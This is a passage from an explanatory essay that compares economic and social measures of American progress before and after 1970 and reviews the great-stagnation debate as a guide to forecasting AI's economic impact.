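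Income and home life were also only loosely connected in the 1930s. Most families who had a mechanical refrigerator by 1940 got it during that decade, when income hardly grew.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity slowed much more clearly than income. Gordon's figures for the whole economy, including government, explain why the two differ.

| Growth a year | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
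|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.82% | 1.75% | 0.97% |
| Hours worked per person | −0.36% | 0.00% | −0.62% |
| Output per person | 2.46% | 1.75% | 0.35% |

From 1920 to 1970 Americans took part of their productivity gains as shorter hours, so output per person grew more slowly than productivity. After 1970 productivity growth fell by about 1.1 percentage points, but hours per person stopped falling, mostly because so many women took paid jobs. Growth in output per person therefore fell by only 0.7 points.

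Gordon's period of fast growth does not match the early period used here, 1900 to 1960. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, gives growth in output per hour of 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour therefore probably grew no faster in the first two decades of the early period than in the late period. Combining Gordon's averages gives roughly 2.4 percent a year for 1900 to 1960 and 1.6 percent for 1970 to 2016. In a guest blog post, Gordon divides the record at 1972 and gets 2.33 percent for the eight decades before and 1.55 percent for the four after. Output per hour slows in both of these comparisons, whereas the slowdown in GDP per person depends on the dates chosen.

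The slowdown in productivity growth was interrupted between 1995 and 2005. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and 3.0 percent from 2000 to 2005, about as fast as during the postwar boom. A forecaster who used only those ten years to represent the computer age would see no slowdown, while one who used 1973 to 1995 would see productivity growth fall by about half. Growth fell back to 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and has since returned to 2.1 percent, the average since 1947.

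Labour productivity is most reliable as a measure where output is easy to count, such as cars or tonnes of steel. Statisticians largely value government services by what they cost to provide, so measured productivity there barely grows, more or less by assumption, as Jones notes. Similar difficulties affect schools and hospitals, which have become a larger share of the economy. Some of the measured slowdown may therefore reflect Americans spending more on services whose improvement is hard to measure.

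### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity shows the sharpest slowdown of the economic measures. Gordon finds that it grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as from 1890 to 1920 or from 1970 to 2014. Education and extra capital per worker added about the same amount to labour productivity growth in all three periods, so he attributes the whole difference in that growth to faster innovation.

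Jones reaches a similar result for the years since 1948 with a slightly different method. He writes output per hour as a product of three terms:

output per hour = (capital ÷ output)^(α/(1−α)) × skills per hour × Z

Here α is capital's share of income, about a third, and Z is total factor productivity, scaled up because better technology also leads firms to buy more machines. With α at a third, Z grows 1.5 times as fast as ordinary total factor productivity, so Jones's figures look higher than Gordon's. The growth rates of the three terms add up to growth in output per hour. From 1948 to 1973, output per hour in private business grew 3.3 percent a year, with Z contributing 3.2 points, skills 0.3 and the capital ratio −0.2. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour grew 1.6 percent a year, and Z contributed only 0.8 points. Z's contribution recovered to about 2.2 points a year between 1995 and 2007,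 then halved. It averaged about 1.3 points a year from 1973 to 2013, less than half the 1948–1973 rate.

Economists disagree about when growth was fastest. A review in Prospect describes Gordon's chart of total factor productivity growth by decade, which climbs from 1900 to a peak of almost 3.5 percent a year by 1950 and then declines unsteadily. Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, accepts that growth peaked in the middle of the century but doubts Gordon's claim that the war caused a great leap forward. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, covered more industries and measured workers' skills better, and found that growth between 1899 and 1941 was lower than earlier estimates. By these estimates, growth in the early period was less uniformly fast than its reputation suggests, and most of the fast growth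 came after 1920.

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labor and capital, so errors in measuring any of the three end up in it. It can also rise because of progress in a small part of the economy. According to a Cato Institute volume, industries that produce information technology make up only about 2.5 percent of output but account for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. This fits Gordon's view that progress after 1970 was concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, while food, clothing, housing and transport improved more slowly.

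### Housework and leisure

The decline in time spent on housework sped up while productivity growth slowed. In a 2009 paper, the economist Valerie Ramey combined old time diaries, in which people recorded their daily activities, with modern surveys. She estimates that women of working age spent about six fewer hours a week on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. The decline was therefore about one hour a decade before 1965 and three hours a decade after, even though taps, washing machines and refrigerators spread mainly in the earlier period.

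The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's explanation, in *More Work for Mother* (1983), is that families who got washing machines began to wash clothes more often, and better-off households stopped sending laundry out or employing servants. The housewife ended up doing alone the work that several people had once shared. After 1965 more women had paid jobs, families were smaller, and men did more at home. Ramey estimates that men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the whole century, so that housework per person increased slightly.

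Housework hours understate how much appliances helped women in the early period, because hours measure neither effort nor results. An hour spent loading a machine is easier than an hour carrying buckets, and families got cleaner clothes and better meals for the same amount of work time.

It is unclear whether leisure grew faster before or after 1970, because no time surveys of the same quality exist for the earlier period. Using five decades of surveys, the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women, depending on how leisure is defined, such as whether it includes sleep, meals and time with children. Ramey and Neville Francis estimated that leisure per person rose only four or five hours a week over the whole twentieth century, partly because they treated childcare and other borderline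 activities differently. Paid work per person clearly fell faster before 1970, but unpaid work by women fell faster after 1965.

### Jobs

Occupational turnover slowed after 1970. Economists measure it by adding up how much each occupation's share of all workers changed over a decade, counting decreases as positive numbers. If farm workers fell from 40 to 30 percent of the workforce, factory workers rose from 20 to 30 percent, and no other share changed, the total would be 20 percentage points.

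In their 2025 paper *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers applied this method to census records going back to 1880 and found less turnover from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured. Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 using records starting in 1850. The early decline of farming, most of which could happen only once, explains much of the contrast. Farm workers' share fell by about 32 percentage points in the early period, or more than five points a decade, and by about two points in total in the late period.

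Occupational turnover doesn't measure changes within a job. Gordon describes the office worker of 1970, who retyped whole documents to correct them and did sums one at a time on a mechanical calculator. By 2005 the same worker had a networked computer, a spreadsheet and an electronic catalogue, but may have had the same job title. Turnover also doesn't measure changes in who holds the jobs, which for a woman who wanted to be a lawyer were larger than any change in the turnover figures. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, cites research showing that white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010.

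The evidence on new kinds of work is less clear. David Autor and three co-authors used the US census's lists of job titles to find those that first appeared in each decade after 1940, such as wind turbine technician. About 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. New titles were mostly in factory and clerical work until 1980, and then mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. The lists can't be used to study the years before 1940, which include most of the early period. They also depend on how thoroughly census staff updated them, so a decade may have many new titles only because the staff were more thorough.

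### Breakthrough patents

Counting patents is a poor way to measure invention, since most patents are trivial. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to find the important ones by comparing the text of patents since 1840. They gave a patent a high score if its wording differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of later ones, which suggests that it introduced something others built on. They called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs.

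Their index has three waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. It has waves both before and after 1970, so it shows no lasting slowdown. Gordon notes that ordinary patent counts also conflict with productivity growth, rising while it fell to its lowest rate on record.

A patent can influence many later patents without changing much outside its industry. A way of arranging circuits on a chip may shape thousands of inventions in computing, while a better sewer pipe shapes few inventions but saves lives. Legal changes that made software easier to patent may also have added to the latest wave. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk got a different result from citations, reporting in 2023 that patents had become much less likely to displace the work they cite, although critics traced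 part of that decline to missing references in the data. Ranking inventions by judgement, as on Nate Silver's ten-point Technological Richter Scale, avoids these problems but depends on the opinions of whoever ranks them.

### Life satisfaction

Surveys of happiness began in the 1940s, so there is no representative measure of how satisfied Americans were in 1900. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans were no happier in 1970 than in 1946, although they had become much richer. The General Social Survey has asked the same question about happiness since 1972 and shows little change for most of that time. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that women's happiness fell relative to men's after the 1970s.

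Self-reported happiness shows no slowdown after 1970 because it hardly rose between 1946 and 1970, even though millions of homes got hot water and refrigerators in those years. This probably reflects the survey question more than the periods, since people choose one of three answers and judge their lives against what they have come to expect. A measure that hardly responds to these changes at home is of little use for forecasting how different life will become.

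### Did the statistics miss the progress?

Some economists argue that the slowdown is partly an illusion because official statistics miss much of the value of new technology. The argument is sound in principle, because statisticians calculate real GDP by dividing spending by a price index. If the index doesn't fully account for improvements in products, it overstates inflation, and measured real GDP grows too slowly.

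William Nordhaus gave the best-known example in the 1990s. He calculated the cost of a given amount of light instead of the cost of candles, kerosene or bulbs. To get figures for ancient times, he bought a Roman oil lamp, burned sesame oil in it and measured its light with a light meter. He concluded that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about 1,000, or 3.6 percent a year.

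Suppose a household spends $100 on lighting in each of two years, and the official index of lighting prices rises 50 percent in between. Its real consumption of lighting then seems to have fallen by a third. But if the price of light itself fell by 90 percent, the household gets ten times as much light.

However, a bias of this kind can explain a slowdown only if it got worse. If the statistics missed one percentage point of growth a year both before and after 1970, true growth would be higher in both periods and the gap between them would be the same. Lighting is awkward for anyone who thinks the bias got worse. By Nordhaus's figures, the ordinary bulb became about three times as efficient between 1900 and 1920 and then hardly improved for decades. (The LED bulbs that spread after 2010 were a large gain for the late period.)

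Gordon argues that the bias was larger before 1970. Consumer price statistics didn't include cars until 1936, after they had already become far better and cheaper. After the Second World War, statisticians adjusted car prices for quality, and later they did the same for computers. Even so, in 1996 a US Senate advisory commission that included Gordon estimated that the consumer price index still overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

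#### Free digital goods

The argument that the bias is growing relies mainly on the internet. A free search engine adds little to GDP beyond its advertising revenue, but it may be worth a great deal to its users. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the value of online services by asking thousands of people how much money they would accept to go without one. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month in 2016 and about $38 in 2017, and the researchers paid some participants who stayed off it. The questions about whole categories of service were hypothetical, and the median answers were about $17,500 a year for all search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps.

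If every American adult valued search engines at $17,500 a year, the total would be more than $4 trillion, or over a fifth of GDP in 2017. There are good reasons to doubt this total, which would be large enough to change the debate. People tend to ask for much more money to give up something they rely on than they would pay to get it. The value people place on not losing every search engine at once is also a poor measure of how much search improved each year, which is what affects growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and three colleagues later estimated that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth, a small fraction of the slowdown. Some free services may also be worth less than users think. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, those who left reported being slightly happier.

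People would also give very large answers to the same question about older goods. In 2012 Gordon proposed a choice between keeping everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, and keeping everything invented since, including the iPhone and Facebook, but losing running water and indoor toilets. Few people would choose the second option. GDP included water bills and plumbers' wages, but not how much more families would have paid to avoid going back to outdoor toilets.

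#### Syverson's test

In a 2017 paper, Chad Syverson tested whether value from digital goods that the statistics miss could explain the productivity slowdown that began around 2004. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the US economy would have been at least $2.7 trillion larger by 2015, or more than $8,000 per American. To explain the slowdown, digital goods would have to be worth that much more than the statistics counted.

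He found four problems with this idea. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much each country used or produced digital technology. Existing estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet fell far short of $2.7 trillion. The industries that make digital products and services would have had to grow several times faster than measured to fill even a modest part of the gap. Finally, if firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away, national income should have risen above measured output. It did, but the difference appeared before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits instead of wages.

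Gordon's international figures support Syverson's comparison of countries. Productivity growth in Western Europe fell from 2.7 percent a year in 1970–1996 to 0.6 percent in 2006–2016, and in the richest East Asian economies from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. Jones adds a comparison within the United States. If bad measurement caused the slowdown, it should be mildest in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure. But total factor productivity growth fell more in manufacturing, from 1.6 percent a year before 2003 to 0.4 percent afterward, than in private business as a whole, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.6 percent.

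Brynjolfsson and colleagues' surveys came after Syverson's paper, and the value they imply for search engines alone exceeds his $2.7 trillion of missing output. Someone who takes that value literally can reject one of his four tests, but the other three don't depend on it. Google had also been running for six years by 2004, so part of its value belongs to the years of fast growth before then. Free digital goods also can't explain why productivity growth halved in 1973, two decades before most people had heard of the web.

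#### What the early accounts missed

The largest omission is longer life. Economists can estimate its value from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. In lecture slides, Jones uses a value of $10 million per life in the United States today, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. People in 1900 had less money and would have paid less to avoid the same risk, but the risks they faced were much greater.

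Crafts applied this approach to the early period. According to Gordon's summary, adding the value of lower mortality tripled the growth rate of GDP per person both from 1900 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1950. Counting the shorter working week raised growth further in the second of these periods. These adjustments depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but even if they were half as large, early growth would still be much faster than official GDP suggests.

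Longer life also added value after 1970, when adults over 65 made their fastest gains. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that the increase in life expectancy since 1970 had been worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly half of GDP. A fair correction for longer life therefore has to raise the figures for both periods. Life expectancy rose more than twice as fast in the early period, but a richer population values each extra year more, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Still, it is hard to find a correction that would make productivity growth in the late period look as good as it did in the middle of the century.

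### The measures compared

| Measure | Early period | Late period | Did it slow? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 2.0% a year | 1.8% a year | Slightly; some dates reverse the result | Hides inequality, leisure and longer life |
| Output per hour | About 2.4% a year | About 1.6% a year | Yes, except in 1995–2005 | Poor for government, health and education |
| Total factor productivity | Fastest in the middle of the century | Less than half the postwar rate | Yes, sharply | A remainder that includes errors |
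| Women's housework | Down 6 hours a week (1900–1965) | Down 12 hours a week (1965–2005) | No, it fell faster | Ignores effort and results |
| Leisure | Few reliable surveys | Up 4 to 9 hours a week (1965–2003) | Unclear | Depends on the definition of leisure |
| Occupational turnover | High, mainly because of farming | Lowest on record (1990–2017) | Yes | Misses changes within jobs |
| New kinds of work | No data before 1940 | Many new titles, increasingly professional | Unclear | Depends on how census lists were kept |
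| Breakthrough patents | A wave in the 1920s and 1930s | A wave after 1980 | No | Influence on patents is not influence on life |
| Life satisfaction | No surveys before the 1940s | Nearly flat | Unclear | People adjust to improvements |
| GDP plus the value of longer life | Up to three times official growth before 1950 | Well above official growth | Probably | Depends on the value given to a life |

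## Why did change slow, according to the great-stagnation debate?

Economists disagree about why progress slowed after 1970, and the cause affects which period a forecaster should use for AI. If good ideas became too hard to find, and AI can do research, the period after 1970 is a poor guide to the next few decades. If progress slowed because nearly every home already has running water, or because building anything takes years of permits, AI would change daily life much less and the period after 1970 may be the better guide.

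### The debate from 1998 to 2016

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the British economist Kay doubted the view, held by many commentators during the dot-com boom, that technology was advancing faster than ever. Internet shopping seemed minor compared with the changes between 1860 and 1960. Someone who lived through that century, he wrote, would have seen cars and aeroplanes replace horses and electricity enter the home, and might have survived to 1960 only because contaminated water and smallpox no longer killed so many people.

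Kay's evidence was a 1967 list of innovations that two futurologists, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, expected by the end of the century. They did well on electronics, foreseeing fax machines, real-time banking and pocket telephones, though not the personal computer. Almost everywhere else they predicted far too much, including personal flying platforms, human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities. Kay says they worked from historic trends in innovation, so in effect they used something like the early period as a reference period for the late one. A forecaster today could make the opposite mistake by extending the late period's slower pace into decades that turn out to be faster.

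The economist Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) gave the slowdown its name. Cowen argued that Americans had grown rich partly by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children who had not yet been sent to school, and the inventions that followed from electricity and the engine. He thought most of it was gone by the 1970s. In Mother Jones' *Needed*, a response to the book, the blogger Kevin Drum said the slowdown was not unusual. He counted only three inventions in several centuries that had greatly raised GDP (the steam engine, electrification and the digital computer) and thought the world was barely halfway through the third. If Drum is right, a lull of a few decades needs no special cause, although three inventions are very few for estimating a base rate.

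Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, made a similar complaint in those years. His venture capital firm's slogan was that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a tweet. Thiel held that progress had continued in computing but largely stopped in the physical world, which is also what Kay found in the 1967 list, and he mostly blamed regulation. Cowen said in an interview with Baskin that by 2023 Thiel had a new explanation, which was that fear of nuclear war had turned people against technology. Cowen wasn't sure he agreed, and thought people valued technology less because it had done less for them since 1973. The timing doesn't fit Thiel's newer explanation well, because Americans were building fallout shelters around 1960, when productivity was growing fast, though attitudes may take a generation to affect what engineers build.

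Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, placed the slowdown in a longer history of three industrial revolutions. The first (1750 to 1830) brought steam engines and railways, the second (1870 to 1900) brought electric light, the internal combustion engine and running water, and in the third, computers began replacing clerical work around 1960. The second revolution's inventions took about a century to have their full effect, whereas computers raised productivity growth for only about eight years, from 1996 to 2004. Gordon suggested that rapid growth might be a single episode in human history. American income per person doubled between 1929 and 1957 and again by 1988, but in a projection he called a fantasy, the next doubling after 2007 takes until about 2100.

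Gordon added six "headwinds" that would slow growth even if invention continued at its recent pace: an ageing population, faltering education, inequality, globalisation, energy and environmental costs, and debt. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, presented the historical part of the argument at length.

By November 2012, the Washington think tank ITIF (2012) was describing a vigorous debate in which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued for robust growth and Cowen for stagnation. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Gordon's university who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, joined the optimists. Luigi Zingales, the host of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, recalled in a November 2026 episode that at a conference in about 2013 Gordon said people had already picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr replied that science builds ladders.

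Mokyr later wrote that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the Civil War. Gordon disputed this by calculating that, if the foreseeable future means 50 years, productivity would have to grow about 6 percent a year, three times its average since 1865. (Growth of 2 percent for 150 years and growth of 6 percent for 50 years both multiply output per hour by a little under 20.) MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, which would require much faster productivity growth than 6 percent a year if the discoveries raised output as fast as they arrived.

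Brynjolfsson argues, against the pessimists, that general-purpose technologies raise productivity only after a delay. Firms first spend heavily on equipment and reorganisation, which hides the early gains, and productivity rises later, a pattern he calls the J-curve. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he says that electricity took about 30 years to have its full effect. Delay is a good explanation for a slow decade or two, but a less convincing one for half a century in which computers raised productivity growth for a while and the gain then faded.

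### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon's main explanation is that the great changes of the early period, such as the end of hauling water, reached a limit once they had spread to nearly every household. The timing supports him, since nearly every American home had a flush toilet by 1970. Other countries provide better evidence because they went through the same process later. Depression and war delayed Western Europe and the richer East Asian economies in adopting the great inventions. From 1950 to 1970, by Gordon's figures, output per hour grew 4.8 percent a year in Western Europe and 6.7 percent in East Asia, compared with 2.6 percent in the United States. Growth then fell in both regions as they finished catching up, which is hard to explain if American politics or schools caused the slowdown.

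Every invention, including the computer, can happen only once, so Gordon's explanation also depends on his judgement that recent inventions matter less than older ones. He says digital technology transformed offices but did less for construction, mining, transport, health care and education. This is a fair description of the decades he studied, but forecasters can't infer from it what will come next, and Gordon denies that everything important has already been invented.

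Some of the limits are also less fixed than they look. Indoor temperature has no room to improve once a house stays at 20 degrees all year. But travel speed, which Gordon calls the best illustration of a one-time change, stopped increasing because of cost and regulation, well before it reached a physical limit. From 1976 to 2003 Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. Airlines gave it up because it cost too much to run, and from 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

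Some improvements to daily life can happen only once, however much research and office work AI does. Families who already have running water, for example, can't gain it again. But a few large chores remain. Ramey's estimates suggest that housework per person hardly fell during the twentieth century, so a machine that cooked, cleaned and put away the laundry would be another one-time change. So would a car that drove itself everywhere, or a machine that could lift and wash a frail parent. These changes require capable robots. In 2018 Gordon described a 2015 robotics contest in which the winning machine took 45 minutes to do chores that a person would finish in ten at most. Robots have improved since then, but a forecaster who accepts Gordon's argument should care more about the price and skill of household robots than about chatbots' test scores.

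AI could also cause a shift like the move off the farm, if it reduces office employment as tractors reduced farm employment. The effect on daily life would probably be smaller, because a family that left a farm in 1920 changed its house, neighbours and daily routine along with its work, while an accountant who changes occupation may keep the same house and neighbours.

### Research that yields less

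In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb proposed that each researcher now contributes less to growth than researchers once did. They start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. In a 2017 draft, which Gordon cites, they found that keeping up this pace took 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The published version raised the figure to 18. An 18-fold increase between 1971 and 2014 means that research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, fell by 6 to 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. For the whole American economy, the four economists estimated a 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s.

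A steady fall in research productivity can't by itself explain why growth slowed around 1973, because the fall was already under way in the middle of the century, when growth was fastest. Something else would also have had to change, such as the number of researchers growing too slowly to make up for the fall. The finding that research productivity fell also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chip designer in 2014 added far more components to a chip than one in 1971, but the percentage increase was no larger.

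Mokyr rejects the idea that technology has diminishing returns. On the 2026 podcast he says that history gives no evidence that people will ever run out of ideas, and that much innovation recombines existing ideas, which is easier when knowledge is easy to reach. Bloom and his co-authors could accept most of this, because they claim that ideas are getting harder to find, not that they will run out. Chip designers had excellent tools, including the computers they had helped improve, but still needed 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as in the early 1970s.

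AI could do more to offset falling research productivity than any other cause of slow change. If research productivity halves every ten years, the research workforce must double every ten years to keep progress steady, and no human population can do that for long. The number of AI systems can grow much faster. If they raised the effective research workforce 32-fold, they would make up for five halvings, or about 50 years of decline. But this calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the work, and people would still have to run some experiments and wait for the results.

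Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old, and ask separately what happens when machines help to produce ideas. Automation of production continued throughout the period when American income grew about 2 percent a year, so further automation of this kind need not speed up growth. There is a stronger case that automated discovery would be something new.

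Gordon cites work by the geneticist Jan Vijg on the rising cost of new drugs, most of which treat fairly rare conditions. AI may suggest better drugs, but testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years. The late period is therefore a better guide to health than to software and chip design, where researchers can test an idea within hours.

### Regulation and energy

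In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that Americans could have had much of what the 1960s futurologists promised. He estimated that the usable energy available to people had grown about 7 percent a year for some three centuries, with about three points coming from population growth, two from greater use per person and two from better efficiency. Energy use per person stopped growing around 1970, and by 2019 it was about a seventh lower than in 1973.

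Hall blamed regulators, lawsuits and a culture that had become hostile to energy, above all to nuclear power. For example, American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, after a wave of liability claims had raised their costs. In a blog post about Gordon's work, Cochrane (2016) also suspected that slow growth came from "government-induced sclerosis" rather than a lack of good ideas.

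The timing fits the argument that regulation slowed change, since Congress passed major environmental laws around 1970. But oil prices also quadrupled in 1973–74, which gave everyone a reason to use less energy whatever the rules. France went ahead with nuclear power and by the 1990s got about three quarters of its electricity from it, yet its productivity growth also slowed. This counts against the idea that cheap nuclear electricity would have sustained the earlier pace of change, though other regulation could still have contributed, since France had plenty of it.

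Flat energy use may also be an effect of the slowdown. Families who already have a car, a heated house and a refrigerator don't need much more energy, and new refrigerators use less than old ones. Gordon's ceilings would then produce the flat line that Hall attributes to regulators. The regulations also had benefits, including cleaner air, which Gwern suspects may be the most important recent improvement in ordinary life.

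Of the proposed causes, regulation is the one AI affects least. A developer can use AI to write a permit application in an afternoon, but the agency still has to rule on it, and neighbours can use AI to write objections. A forecaster who agrees with Hall should expect homes, roads and power stations to change at roughly the late-period rate until legislatures act. Governments can act quickly. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, when new vaccines had usually taken many years.

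### Spending that shifts to services

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did when the composer wrote it. Because musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, concerts become more expensive compared with goods that factories make more and more efficiently. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it applies to teaching, nursing and much of government. As people get richer they spend more of their income on such services, which slows growth in the whole economy even if every industry keeps improving as fast as before.

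Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in goods and 0.5 percent in services. When goods make up 60 percent of the economy, overall growth is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 percent. When goods fall to 30 percent of the economy, overall growth falls to 1.25 percent, even though each sector is improving as fast as before.

The shift in spending explains only part of the slowdown, because Jones's figures showed that productivity growth also fell within manufacturing after 2003. The size of the shift's effect is also uncertain because statisticians have trouble measuring the output of schools and hospitals.

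In a January 2026 interview that TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026) summarises, Cowen forecasts that AI will add only about half a percentage point a year to American growth, because services that make up roughly half of the economy (government, non-profits, universities and health care) resist change. Even so, an economy growing 2.5 percent a year would be about 16 percent larger after 30 years than one growing 2 percent.

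How much this cause matters depends on what people are buying. Much of the cost of a hospital or university is office work such as billing, scheduling and record-keeping, and AI can do a lot of it. But patients also want someone to examine them, and parents want an adult in the classroom. If AI made the office work nearly free, the remaining human tasks would account for most of the cost. They would also be weak links, meaning tasks that hold back total output however cheap the others become. Cutting a hospital's administrative bill would make care cheaper but change little about a patient's day.

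### Slower growth as a by-product of success

In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath argued that most of the slowdown came from things people wanted. Growth in GDP per person fell from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 percent in the early twenty-first. He attributed roughly 0.8 points of the fall to slower growth in human capital, meaning workers' education and experience and their number relative to the population. As families became richer and women gained more control over their lives, couples had fewer children and the population aged. About 0.2 points more came from the shift to services, which happened because goods had become cheap. He traced most of the rest to workers changing jobs and moving house less often.

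Smith's *How technology has changed the world since I was young* (Noahpinion) cites Vollrath as showing that such factors can explain the entire productivity slowdown without any slowdown in technology. That goes a little too far, because Vollrath was mainly explaining the years after 2000. Productivity growth first fell in 1973, when the large postwar generation was entering the workforce and more women were taking jobs.

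Education also has less effect on output per hour than on Vollrath's broader measure. Gordon reports that average schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 14.0 by 2016. Education's contribution to growth fell from about 0.4 percentage points a year in 1960–1980 to under 0.3 in 1980–2005. That drop is a fraction of the 1.1-point fall in productivity growth he found after 1970. Gordon and Vollrath differ partly because Gordon is explaining output per hour, and an ageing population lowers output per person mainly by reducing the number of people at work.

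If Vollrath is right, forecasters shouldn't expect growth to return to its old rate on its own, because nobody is going to reverse the move to smaller families in order to raise GDP. AI could reduce the effect on growth. A country with fewer workers for each pensioner can still produce more if software does a growing share of the work, and a slowdown in schooling matters less if AI supplies the skills. But it would be odd to call this a return to the early period, because income would grow again while fewer people worked, and old people would still need care.

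### Has the stagnation ended?

Cowen was among the first of the pessimists to declare the stagnation over. In *The end of our 50-year stagnation*, Cowen (2021) argued that breakthroughs in science and medicine were ending it. In his 2023 interview with Baskin, he pointed to mRNA vaccines, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and green energy. He credited computers and the internet, which he thought had taken decades to produce results. Brynjolfsson's position is similar.

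A few weeks after the interview, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen, 2023) argued that almost everyone Cowen was addressing had lived in a bubble "outside of history", with American dominance and no truly radical technological change. He thought AI would return them to "moving" history, which they were unprepared for. Cowen was speaking of Americans, and a retired factory worker in Seoul or Shenzhen has already lived through a great deal of "moving" history.

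Cowen's essay raises a problem for forecasters who use any historical reference period. He points out that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and he recommends "radical agnosticism" about the long-run effects of AI. Yet by 2026 he predicted half a percentage point of extra growth. These positions are compatible if AI overturns institutions and occupations without adding much to GDP. In a talk on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), Cowen said that people would spend a long time rebuilding all human institutions.

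The productivity figures don't settle whether the stagnation ended around 2020. American output per hour has grown faster since then, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and code). Syverson (2026) found mixed evidence on whether sectors that adopted AI more heavily had larger gains in productivity growth. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites an estimate that American labour productivity grew just 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, after removing the effect of running people and machines harder. Cowen may be right about the date even if AI had little to do with it. The pickup could also fade, as the one between 1995 and 2005 did.

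Gordon still held his view in March 2025, when he told Marketplace that AI was "not going to be a revolution". He expects it to raise productivity, but says that recent inventions such as smartphones were minor compared with the change from horses to trucks and from trains to aeroplanes. He also doubts that AI can automate enough work to matter much for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, who has a bet with him about productivity growth in the 2020s, is more hopeful, partly because his own study found that AI raised the productivity of customer service agents by as much as 34 percent.

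One of Gordon's two reasons has weakened, because AI can now do a much larger share of office tasks than in early 2025. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider GDP growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. Even that would be faster than the 3.7 percent a year that Gordon gives for total American output from 1920 to 1970. His other reason, the comparison with trucks and aeroplanes, doesn't depend on how many office tasks AI can do, and nothing since 2025 has yet changed American homes or journeys on that scale.

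## Is AI more like electricity or more like the computer?

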